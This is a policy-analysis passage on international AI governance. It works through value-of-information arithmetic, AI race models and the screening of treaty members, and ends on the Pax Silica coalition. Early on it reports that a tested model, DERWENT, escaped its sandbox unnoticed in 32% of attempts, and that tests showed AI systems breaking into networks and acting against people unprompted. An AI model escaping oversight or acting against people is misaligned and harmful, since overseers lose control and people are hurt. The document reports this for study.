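An outsider who looks only at released models will also misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation very hard to believe. Estimates of one country's lead over another have the same problem, because comparing released models may miss the best ones on either side.

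Governments do not have equal access to this knowledge. The American government could legally demand Anthropic's data, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has urged Congress to do. China has no such power over Anthropic, nor does the United States over a laboratory in Hangzhou. Britain's AISI tests some models before their public release. The newest model it tested in the sandbox experiment, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, and AISI has not revealed whose model it is.

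Full disclosure would still leave many questions unanswered. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. METR's team did not all agree on its main conclusion, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. The table separates what a leading developer might know from what nobody knows.

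| Question | What a leading developer may know | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | How good its unreleased models are, and how fast its methods are improving | Whether AI-driven research will keep accelerating |
| Alignment | How its unreleased models behaved in tests | Whether today's methods will work on much stronger systems |
| Attack and defense | Software flaws that its models have found and nobody has repaired | Which side will gain once both use AI fully |
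| Value of a lead | How far its best model is ahead of those its rivals have released | Whether being ahead will bring lasting power |

Companies' private knowledge is most useful for predicting the pace of AI progress over the next year or so, since their measurements bear directly on it. It helps least with the alignment of future systems, because no company can test a model it has not built.

### The case that the unknown is shrinking

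One could argue that all this exaggerates how mysterious AI is, since some trends in capability have been very regular. METR reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024, which is a nearly 400-fold increase over five years. A government that had extrapolated this trend would have been better prepared than one that waited for certainty. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide, but all of it implies faster progress than before, so negotiators can reasonably stop planning for a slowdown.

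Some AI dangers are no longer hypothetical. At the start of 2026, negotiators could reasonably doubt that an AI system would break into a well-secured network by itself, or act against real people when nobody had asked it to. Tests have since shown that both can happen. States can agree on rules against these dangers without having a complete theory of AI.

This is a good reason not to treat AI as completely unpredictable, but it applies better to existing systems than to future ones. People who followed the trends closely still misjudged the past year. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

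Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. One reason is that few tests are still difficult for the models. For example, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, so their success rates cannot show which is the better hacker or how much better the next model will be.

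Faster progress also makes each measurement go out of date sooner. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate, models could advance by as much as they used to in four years, or in 2.6 to 6 years across METR's range. Negotiators may know less about the AI their treaty will govern, even if they know more about today's AI than anyone did a year ago.

### Which questions would remain if every state meant well

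If every state wanted only to be safe and knew that the others did too, the value of a lead would hardly matter. A state that fell behind would have no reason to fear the leader, and might even welcome another state funding the research. But states that mean well but cannot prove it would still worry about who was ahead.

The question of attack and defense would still matter, though less. Even if governments stopped fearing each other's hackers, criminals would still have cheap open models. States would need to know which systems were most exposed and how long they had to repair them before such tools became widespread.

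Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress would remain too, because even friendly governments could set a limit that new training methods made useless within a year. They could reduce this uncertainty by sharing what their companies had learned, but the companies would object, and the information might speed up the progress the governments were trying to manage.

Good intentions would help least with alignment. A system that escapes its developer's control could harm every country, whatever the developer intended. Even if governments told one another everything they knew about their models, they would still not know whether their methods would control the next ones.

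## Calculating which uncertainty matters more to a decision

A government preparing for negotiations has limited time, money and spies, so it has to choose which unknown to work on first. The choice should depend on whether an answer would change what the government does, and an answer to the unknown it knows least about may not.

For example, Newsweek reported in 1947 that Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one (cited in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). That knowledge would have changed his choice. But the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became clear that Germany would lose the war, so similar news seems to have made little difference to the people running it.

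### The value of information

The value of information is how much better a decision maker can expect to do by settling one unknown before choosing. For an unknown *X*, such as whether AI is dangerous, the formula is

value of learning *X* = E[max E(*u* | *X*)] − max E(*u*).

Here *u* is the payoff, E means an average weighted by probability, and max means picking the option with the highest average payoff. The first term is the expected payoff if the decision maker learns *X* before choosing, and the second is the expected payoff if it chooses now. If the same option is best whatever *X* turns out to be, the two terms are equal and the information has no value.

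Suppose a state must either restrain itself, by pausing its most advanced AI work, or press on. It doesn't know whether AI is dangerous. It also doesn't know whether its rival would reciprocate by pausing, or exploit the pause to get ahead. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Rival reciprocates, AI dangerous | Rival reciprocates, AI harmless | Rival exploits, AI dangerous | Rival exploits, AI harmless |
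|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −10 | −100 | −40 |
| Press on | −80 | 0 | −80 | 0 |

A state that pauses loses a little if AI turns out to be harmless, because the state has given up benefits for nothing. It loses much more if its rival takes advantage of the pause. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that pressing on has the same result whatever the rival intends.

In case 1, the state thinks AI is probably harmless and the rival probably cooperative. In case 2, it is nearly sure that AI is dangerous and has no idea what the rival would do. For now, we assume the two unknowns are independent, so the chance of any combination is the product of the separate chances.

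| Step | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is dangerous | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that the rival reciprocates | 80% | 50% |
| **Choosing now** | | |
| Restrain | (0.24 × 0) + (0.56 × −10) + (0.06 × −100) + (0.14 × −40) = −17.2 | (0.45 × 0) + (0.05 × −10) + (0.45 × −100) + (0.05 × −40) = −47.5 |
| Press on | 0.3 × −80 = −24 | 0.9 × −80 = −72 |
| Better choice | Restrain, −17.2 | Restrain, −47.5 |
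| **Learning about AI first** | | |
| If dangerous | Restrain, 0.2 × −100 = −20 (pressing on: −80) | Restrain, 0.5 × −100 = −50 (pressing on: −80) |
| If harmless | Press on, 0 (restraint: −16) | Press on, 0 (restraint: −25) |
| Average | (0.3 × −20) + (0.7 × 0) = −6 | (0.9 × −50) + (0.1 × 0) = −45 |
| Value of learning | −6 + 17.2 = **11.2** | −45 + 47.5 = **2.5** |
| **Learning the rival's intentions first** | | |
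| If it reciprocates | Restrain, 0.7 × −10 = −7 (pressing on: −24) | Restrain, 0.1 × −10 = −1 (pressing on: −72) |
| If it exploits | Press on, −24 (restraint: −58) | Press on, −72 (restraint: −94) |
| Average | (0.8 × −7) + (0.2 × −24) = −10.4 | (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −72) = −36.5 |
| Value of learning | −10.4 + 17.2 = **6.8** | −36.5 + 47.5 = **11.0** |

In both cases the state would restrain itself if it had to choose now. In case 1, learning the truth about AI is worth more than learning the rival's intentions, because there is a 70% chance the state would find that it could safely press on. In case 2 that chance is only 10%, and learning the rival's intentions is worth over four times as much as learning the truth about AI.

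The two cases differ in two ways, so it is worth changing one probability at a time.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance that the rival reciprocates | Value of learning about AI | Value of learning intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 50% | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.5 | 11.0 |

In this example, making the rival less trustworthy brings the value of learning its intentions close to the value of learning about AI, but doesn't change which is larger. Making AI more dangerous does change this, so as agreement grows that AI is dangerous, learning the rival's intentions becomes more valuable than learning about AI. The value of learning intentions doesn't always rise in absolute terms. With a rival that is 80% likely to reciprocate, the value of learning its intentions falls from 6.8 to 4.4 as the danger rises, but the value of learning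 about AI falls much further because the state has less left to learn about it.

Which uncertainty matters more depends on the mistakes a state can still make after resolving each one. A state that knows the truth about AI can still go wrong by restraining itself when AI is dangerous and its rival exploits the restraint, which loses it 20 more than pressing on would. A state that knows its rival's intentions can still go wrong by pausing alongside a cooperative rival when AI is harmless, which loses it 10. In case 1, the expected loss from these mistakes is 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 for the state that knows about AI and 0.56 × 10 = 5.6 for the state that knows about its rival. The difference, 4.4, equals the gap between 11.2 and 6.8.

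The answer depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. A government that shared Scott Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China pulled away would consider −100 far too mild a payoff for being exploited. Changing only that figure to −200 raises the value of learning the rival's intentions in case 1 to 12.8, while the value of learning about AI stays at 11.2. Two governments that assign the same probabilities could therefore disagree about what to investigate because one is more afraid of losing.

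Resolving a large uncertainty can also be worth nothing. Suppose the state puts the danger at 10% but has no idea whether its rival would reciprocate. Even if the rival would cooperate, the state would do slightly better to press on (−8) than to pause (−9), so knowing the rival's intentions would not change its choice. Learning whether AI is dangerous is worth 3, even though the state is already 90% sure that it isn't.

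### Evidence that is sometimes wrong

Any test or spy can be wrong, so suppose the state can get evidence on either question that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true.

| | About AI, perfect | About AI, 80% right | About intentions, perfect | About intentions, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 11.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Case 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 11.0 | 1.7 |

In case 2, a reassuring test result would only lower the chance of danger from 90% to 69%. The state would still restrain itself, so the test has no value. Evidence about intentions also loses most of its value, because a false alarm does so much harm. A state that wrongly concludes its rival is an exploiter will race against a country that would have stopped, and can expect −72 instead of −1.

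Studying the less important unknown can therefore make sense if the evidence about it is much better. In case 2, a perfect answer about AI (2.5) is worth more than an 80% reliable answer about the rival (1.7). This matters because a rival's conduct reveals little about its intentions when its beliefs about AI are also unknown.

### When the rival learns too

So far we have assumed that the rival behaves the same way whatever the state learns. Under that assumption, information can never hurt the state, because the state can always ignore it. But news about AI rarely reaches only one government, and a rival that hears it may act differently.

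Suppose that in case 1 both sides learn whether AI is dangerous. If news of danger raises the chance of reciprocation from 80% to 95%, restraint becomes safer and the information is worth 15.7 instead of 11.2. But the rival might instead conclude that such a dangerous technology must also be powerful, and the chance of reciprocation might fall to 40%. The information is then worth −0.8, so the state would be better off if neither side had learned anything.

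Researchers have built several models of races in which each side considers the other's likely conduct when choosing its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster.

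A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then compare three situations. In one, no team knows any capability, even its own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, everyone knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

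| Enmity | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance can be so safe because a team may gain nothing by cutting corners. If one of two teams in the top row, both at full safety, cuts its safety by a small amount, say 0.02, its chance of winning rises by half of that, or 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 1, so the team gains 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.02 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 and cancels the gain.

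A team that knows its own capability is low has more reason to take risks. With an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 out of 2 chooses a safety of only 0.2. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the teams. If the leader is ahead by 1 or more, it can choose full safety, but if it is ahead by 0.1, it cuts its safety to 0.1 to stay in front. With five teams instead of two, and everything else as in the top row, the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 60% even if no team knows its own or anyone else's capability.

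Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI developers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability. Developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which methods would work, so their ignorance was partly about the technology. On this model, a discovery that shows everyone how to build powerful AI could make a race more dangerous, whereas one might hope for the opposite effect from evidence of how harmful an accident would be.

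### How much a small lead decides

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this in a model of two states. The chance that state *i* wins is

*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) ÷ (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where *k* is each state's capability minus its safety, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% of the time if *m* is 5, and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

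A state that knows nothing about capabilities is still at least as safe as one that knows only its own. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. In the example they plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this holds when *m* is below about 6. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners on safety if its rival is equally capable, so both become more careful. If capabilities are secret, a weak state keeps taking risks even when its rival is too far ahead for the weak state to have a real chance.

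The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit their model unevenly. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, hoping to discourage the United States. American analysts believed their country was far behind, and it rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. So although secrecy may have started the buildup, it cannot explain why the buildup continued.

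The atomic bomb better supports the claim about decisiveness, because less uncertainty about the technology made the race more intense. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the British and American governments were far more certain that a bomb was possible, and American spending on it soared.

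Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states treat a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress. They warned against hype because experts at the time thought human-level AI was decades away. Many forecasts have since become much shorter, so by their reasoning AI has moved toward the conditions in which public knowledge of who is ahead does harm. A state that thinks a small lead means little may still cut corners if it believes its rival disagrees.

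In the model, a state that minds disaster less chooses less safety, and a more careful rival then lowers its own safety to keep up. The problem gets worse if the loser can also cause a disaster while testing its technology, as the loser of an AI race probably could. Each state then bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

### Information that makes a deal possible

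The two models above can't include a treaty, because each side chooses once and then the race ends. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race that continues for many periods. In each period, a state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both sides. Some discovery will eventually lead to "transformative AI," but nobody knows which.

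The leader can offer the laggard a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes for good. Information now lets each side punish the other for cheating, which is impossible in a one-off race.

The deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little threat to share. Surprisingly, the deal also depends on high stakes. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

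They also test what happens when one side cannot observe the other. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, a deal can still hold when accidents are likely or severe enough, or transformative AI is far enough away, to make cheating unattractive. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. This works for some parameter values, but the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing left to share.

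Stafford and Trager think Armstrong and colleagues found information harmful largely because the teams in their model know exactly how to outdo each other, and because doing slightly more guarantees victory. As long as nobody knows what transformative AI requires, Stafford and Trager expect knowledge of the other side's progress and actions to do more good. Their argument is persuasive for early research but weakens as developers learn which methods work.

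| Model | What the two sides may learn | When information raises risk | When it lowers risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Their own and each other's capabilities | Nearly always, compared with complete ignorance | When enmity and the importance of capability are low, public knowledge beats private |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same | When a small lead decides the race | When luck matters more, public knowledge beats private |
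| Stafford and Trager | Each other's research and discoveries | Not a feature of the model | When it helps each side see whether the other is keeping a deal |

None of these models can directly measure the value of learning a rival's intentions, because they all assume that each side already knows how hostile the other is. They do show that hostility matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23% when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyzes a related model, finds that when the competitors are only moderately adversarial, a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

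A government deciding what to share would sensibly consider each technical question separately. Evidence of how much harm an accident would do gives every state a reason for caution, and evidence of compliance can support a deal, but evidence that two states are nearly level in AI development may make both reckless.

### If the two unknowns are linked

The worked example treated the danger of AI and the rival's intentions as unrelated, but they may be linked. A rival has more reason to hold back if AI threatens it too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states choose more safety as the harm from a disaster grows, and in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader may share technology with a laggard, however far behind, if accidents would do enough harm. But greater danger could also go with more hostile intentions, since the most dangerous systems may be the most useful for coercion. Fear can also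 make a rival's precautions look like an attack. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that differences in perception compound technical uncertainty, so that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to others.

One can check how much this matters by holding fixed the probability that AI is dangerous and the probability that the rival exploits restraint, while varying the probability that both are true.

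| | Chance that both fears come true | Value of learning about AI | Value of learning intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, lowest possible | 0% | 13 | 8 |
| Case 1, unrelated | 6% | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Case 1, highest possible | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| Case 2, lowest possible | 40% | 4 | 12 |
| Case 2, unrelated | 45% | 2.5 | 11 |
| Case 2, highest possible | 50% | 1 | 10 |

The values change considerably but stay in the same order, so in both cases a government could decide what to investigate first without knowing how the two unknowns are linked. A link can also mean that resolving one unknown is enough. In the top row, the rival is always cooperative when AI is dangerous, so a state that learned whether AI is dangerous would know everything it needed to make the right choice.

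### If nobody can supply the probabilities

Alexander Wendt objects that rational design treats uncertainty as measurable risk, and his objection applies to these calculations too. He cites a 1921 book by the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished the two. In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), Wendt adds that explaining institutions concerns the past, while making them concerns the future. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, so "30%" may be a guess that looks like a measurement. Koremenos and colleagues said that game theorists were still working out how to handle uncertainty that can't be measured.

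Some economists think the distinction makes no practical difference. Cambridge Judge Business School summarizes their view this way. Since people can bet on almost anything, one can argue that rational decision makers always act as if they had exact probabilities in mind. The mathematician Frank Ramsey gave a reason they should. Suppose someone will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI is dangerous, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it isn't. That person spends $120 and collects $100 whether or not AI is dangerous. People can rule out such a guaranteed loss, called a "Dutch book," only if the probabilities they bet on are consistent.

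Followers of Knight and John Maynard Keynes answer that rational people refuse most bets. An article on radical uncertainty from SUERF, a European network for financial research, points out that many people expected a pandemic, but that it makes no sense to ask how likely one was to break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

This is a good answer for a person at a betting shop, but a government cannot refuse the bet on AI. If it declines to estimate anything, it will still either pause or press on. What it can refuse is false precision. Often it only needs to know which side of a threshold it is on. With the payoffs in the worked example, and with the two unknowns unrelated again, the thresholds are:

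| Chance that the rival reciprocates | Restraint is the better choice if the danger exceeds | Intentions are worth more than the truth about AI if the danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | 11% |
| 50% | 45% | 33% |
| 80% | 21% | 67% |
| 90% | 16% | 82% |

A government should restrain itself and study AI first if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to reciprocate and estimates the danger at anywhere from 25% to 65%. It doesn't need more precise estimates.

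Ranges cannot account for outcomes that nobody has thought of, which is the harder part of Wendt's objection. Such an omission matters only if it hurts one option more than the other. If an overlooked disaster would lower the state's payoff by 30 whether it paused or continued, neither the choice nor the value of information changes. But the table of payoffs also leaves out the possibility that a pause might drive AI research into secret military laboratories, which would make only pausing less attractive. Negotiators would do better to look for missing outcomes of this kind before refining the second decimal place of a probability.

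If the chance that Washington or Beijing would reciprocate restraint is anywhere from 20% to 80%, the range that the public record leaves open, uncertainty about intentions matters more whenever the danger from AI is above 67%. If the danger is below 11%, knowing the rival's intentions wouldn't change the decision, because the state would press on regardless. Between 11% and 67%, which uncertainty matters more depends on how likely the rival is to reciprocate. A government that put the danger at 50%, Paul Christiano's figure for an all-out race, should restrain itself if it thought its rival more than 46% likely to reciprocate. It should investigate the danger from AI before its rival's intentions only if it put that chance above 67%.

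## What screening members for good intentions can and cannot do

To learn a rival's intentions without relying on spies, a government can set conditions for joining an agreement and see who is willing to meet them. Koremenos and colleagues predict that membership will be more restrictive when states are less certain of one another's preferences.

### How an entry cost sorts states

The World Trade Organization requires applicants to bring their main economic rules into line with its own. NATO admits a state only once it has met certain domestic political requirements and brought its armed forces up to an agreed standard. Koremenos and colleagues argue that such conditions are informative because they are burdensome. A state that shares the group's goals will accept the burden, while one that intends to break the rules usually won't.

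Suppose a sincere state, which intends to keep the rules of an AI agreement, values membership at 10. An insincere state values it at 4 because it plans to cheat and expects to lose the benefits once others catch it. Each joins if it values membership more than what it must give up to join.

| Entry cost | Sincere state's net gain | Insincere state's net gain | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Both |
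| 6 | 4 | −2 | Only the sincere state |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Neither |

A cost of 6 produces a separating equilibrium, in which only the sincere state joins and observers can tell the two types apart. Any cost between 4 and 10 has the same effect. Below 4 both types join, and above 10 neither does, so observers learn nothing about either. If the cost is a pure sacrifice, the best figure is just above 4, because a higher one takes more from sincere states without separating the types any better. But negotiators can only guess at these values, and if membership is worth 7 to the insincere state, a cost of 6 will not keep it out.

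The Soviet Union could join the ban on biological weapons while keeping its own weapons because joining placed so little burden on it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been better at screening out states that would cheat. Koremenos and colleagues note that states unwilling to accept its terms have generally refused to sign rather than signing and cheating. Exceptions include Iran, which was already a member when it began its secret nuclear program.

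This kind of sorting works only if insincere states value membership less than sincere ones do, and in AI the opposite may be true. If members share their best research, a state that wants to exploit that research might value membership at 12. At an entry cost of 11, the insincere state would join and the sincere one would stay out.

The economist Michael Spence's work on education suggests a solution. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. An entry condition for an AI agreement should likewise be harder to meet for a state with something to hide. For example, opening data centers to inspectors might impose a burden of 6 on a sincere state and 15 on a state with a banned project. If membership is worth less than 15 to the insincere state, it will stay out, even though it values membership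 more than the sincere state does. But inspections are also a heavy burden for honest governments with military secrets.

Even a well-chosen condition sorts states by whether they think membership is worth what it requires, which depends on more than their intentions. A well-meaning government that thinks AI is harmless might value a safety agreement at only 4. A poor country might value it at 10 but be unable to afford the inspections. Members would be wrong to take either state's absence as a sign of bad faith.

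An entry test also assesses only the government in power when a state joins. A later government may have different intentions, and the state will already be a member.

### How NATO's enlargement looked from outside

In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, uses this enlargement to illustrate the screening conjecture. Candidates had to meet standards, including democratic government and civilian control of the armed forces, that only states committed to cooperation would be willing to meet. The enlargement built trust between NATO and its new members but damaged trust between NATO and Russia.

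NATO could use the criteria to judge how applicants were likely to behave as allies, but Russia was more concerned with how a larger NATO would behave toward Russia. Some conditions could both reassure the members and alarm Russia. A country that modernizes its army to join NATO proves its commitment to its new allies, but it also puts a stronger army closer to Russia.

In Kydd's formal model, enlarging an alliance is less provocative when the membership criteria are stricter. An aggressive alliance would want more members than strict criteria allow, so an alliance that turns away useful applicants looks less aggressive. If the criteria are strict enough, enlargement may even reassure the outsider. By contrast, many people in the policy debate concluded that any enlargement would provoke Russia.

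What the criteria measure probably matters as well as how strict they are. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that an alliance is aggressive, and then sees how it chooses its members. With invented probabilities, Bayes's rule gives:

| How the alliance chooses members | Chance a defensive alliance would do this | Chance an aggressive one would | Outsider's new estimate that it is aggressive |
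|---|---|---|---|
| By strict criteria that any state could meet | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| By admitting almost anyone | 25% | 40% | 41% |
| By admitting only the outsider's rivals | 15% | 40% | 53% |

An AI agreement open to any state with proven safety practices, including the members' main rival, would give that rival less reason for fear than one open only to the members' friends, even if both were equally hard to join.

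### How well the theory did in tests

The eight case studies that tested the theory of rational design produced 37 findings. Koremenos and colleagues counted nearly 70% of them as strongly positive and about 11% as strongly negative. The rest were qualified, and more of these went against the theory than supported it. The results on membership were mixed.

| Prediction | Cases that addressed it | Result |
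|---|---|---|
| Membership is more restrictive when states are less sure of one another's preferences | 2 | Supported in both |
| Membership is more restrictive when states are more tempted to cheat | 3 | Contradicted in all three, in two of them with qualifications |
| Membership is more inclusive when states disagree more about how to share the gains | 3 | Supported in all three, in one of them weakly |

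Koremenos and colleagues were surprised that the prediction about cheating failed. They had expected states to enforce agreements by excluding those that would not cooperate. On reflection, they noted that international institutions rarely expel members.

Exclusion also doesn't help when an outsider causes the harm. If German factories dump chemicals in a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany leaves the river just as dirty. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, who wrote the environmental case study, concluded that the victims need to persuade the polluter to join, for instance by paying it. A country with a dangerous AI project is in much the same position as the polluter.

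The two cases that support screening are weaker than they look. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of “Rational Design”*, points out that Kydd assumed different levels of uncertainty in a model rather than measuring them in the real world. The other case is James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war, which any state can join by ratifying them, so membership is not restrictive. An open treaty can still sort states if ratifying it is costly, so Morrow's case may support the idea of a costly signal, but it does not show that uncertain states restrict membership.

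Duffield also criticizes how the project measured its variables. States are always somewhat unsure of one another, so a study that finds some uncertainty and some restriction proves little. A proper test would compare cases of high and low uncertainty, but most authors recorded only whether uncertainty was present. Five of the eight studies were about economics, and none was about science or technology. Duffield thinks that at best two or three could test the theory systematically.

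He also objects that the theory leaves out obvious causes, including power, states' underlying interests, their ideas about how the world works, and existing institutions. A strong state may choose members it can pay or pressure, or build on a group it already leads. An observer who assumed that every selective group was screening for good intentions would misread both cases.

Duffield still calls the project a valuable contribution and thinks more research could fix most of these faults. But even a perfect record would not show that screening makes states safer.

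### Accidents in sincere states

How much safer screening makes states depends on where the danger comes from. Imagine five states developing frontier AI, each with a 5% chance per year of an accident that harms everyone. Two of them are insincere, and deliberate misuse adds 5 percentage points to the risk from each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.95³ × 0.90² = 30.6%.

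Suppose the three sincere states correctly identify the other two and form a group without them. If the excluded states carry on as before, the chance of disaster is still 30.6%, because the members have learned whom they can trust but no AI system has become safer.

The group can do better if its members share what they know about preventing accidents. The table is based on the assumption that sharing halves the risk of an accident in every state that takes part.

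| Arrangement | Risk from each sincere state | Risk from each insincere state | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, with or without a screened group | 5% | 10% | 30.6% |
| Only the three sincere states share | 2.5% | 10% | 24.9% |
| All five share | 2.5% | 7.5% | 20.7% |
| All five share, but this doubles the risk of misuse | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% |

If sharing has no effect on misuse, it is better to include every state. Insincere states still misuse AI as often as before, but they have fewer accidents, since they presumably want to avoid accidents too.

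Even if all five states were sincere, the chance of disaster would be 22.6% if they shared no safety knowledge. In this example, sharing safety knowledge with two states that mean harm does slightly more good than reforming both of them and sharing nothing.

The result changes if the shared knowledge also helps with misuse, since a method that makes an AI system more reliable might also make it a more reliable weapon. If sharing doubles the risk of misuse, including all five states is barely better than having no agreement, and the screened group is safer. Sharing cuts each insincere state's accident risk by 2.5 percentage points, so including those states is worthwhile as long as sharing raises the risk of misuse by less than that.

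Real screening would also make mistakes. Suppose sharing doubles the risk of misuse, so the screened group is the right choice. Wrongly excluding one sincere state would raise the chance of disaster from 24.9% to 26.8%, and wrongly admitting one insincere state would raise it to 27.0%. The two mistakes are almost equally harmful, so a stricter test is not necessarily safer.

### When exclusion helps

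Some knowledge is too dangerous to share with everyone, such as a list of unrepaired software flaws. Other knowledge, such as a description of how an accident happened, is often much less useful to an attacker, so states don't have to treat it all alike. Suppose half of the reduction in accidents comes from harmless information that all five states share, and the three sincere states share the rest only with each other. The chance of disaster is then 22.8%, lower than with either a fully closed group or an open one that leaks.

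Exclusion can also help if it slows the outsiders down, for instance by denying them chips. In the example, exclusion would have to cut the risk from each outsider by more than a quarter to beat an open group that doesn't leak. Halving that risk would lower the chance of disaster to 16.4%.

It is uncertain whether exclusion could slow a real rival that much. China's best models are only a few months behind America's, despite China's shortage of chips. Excluded states may also take more risks to catch up. If exclusion frightened the two outsiders into cutting corners and raised their accident risk from 5% to 7.5%, the chance of disaster with a screened group would rise from 24.9% to 29.0%. That would cancel most of the benefit of sharing among the three members.

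The most doubtful assumption in the example is that insincere states are as careful as sincere ones. A government that wants to dominate others may well accept a higher risk of accidents to get there first. Suppose the two insincere states are careless enough that each has a 15% risk of an accident, in addition to its 5% risk of misuse. With no agreement, the chance of disaster would be 45.1%, compared with 22.6% if those two states were like the others, so half the danger comes from their intentions.

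Sharing safety knowledge with the two reckless states might not reduce the risk. A government willing to accept a 15% risk could use the knowledge to go faster at the same level of risk. The chance of disaster would then be 40.7% whether or not the group admitted the two states, and even a small increase in misuse would make it better to keep them out. Members could also use screening to decide where to concentrate their spying and export controls. These are the strongest reasons to care about intentions, but exclusion alone would leave both states as reckless as before.

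Negotiators could also use the entry condition to make states more careful. Suppose each state must spend 3 on independent tests and secure laboratories before it can join. Membership is worth at least 4 to every state, so they all pay, and the members learn nothing about one another's intentions. But if the spending halves the risk of accidents, the chance of disaster falls to 20.7%. Raising the cost to 6 would drive the insincere states away, and their accident risk would go back up. Negotiators who mainly fear accidents should therefore ask for useful safety work that every state is willing to do, while those who mainly fear theft and misuse have reason to require more spending.

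### Pax Silica

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of what it calls trusted partners that aims to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists the seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar joined in January. In June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the European Union had joined. By then, the members also included Argentina, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

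Governments in and around the group have signed three separate documents.

| Document | Signatories | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 by June 2026 | Expand access to AI and encourage its use |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 by August 2026 | Strengthen supply chains |
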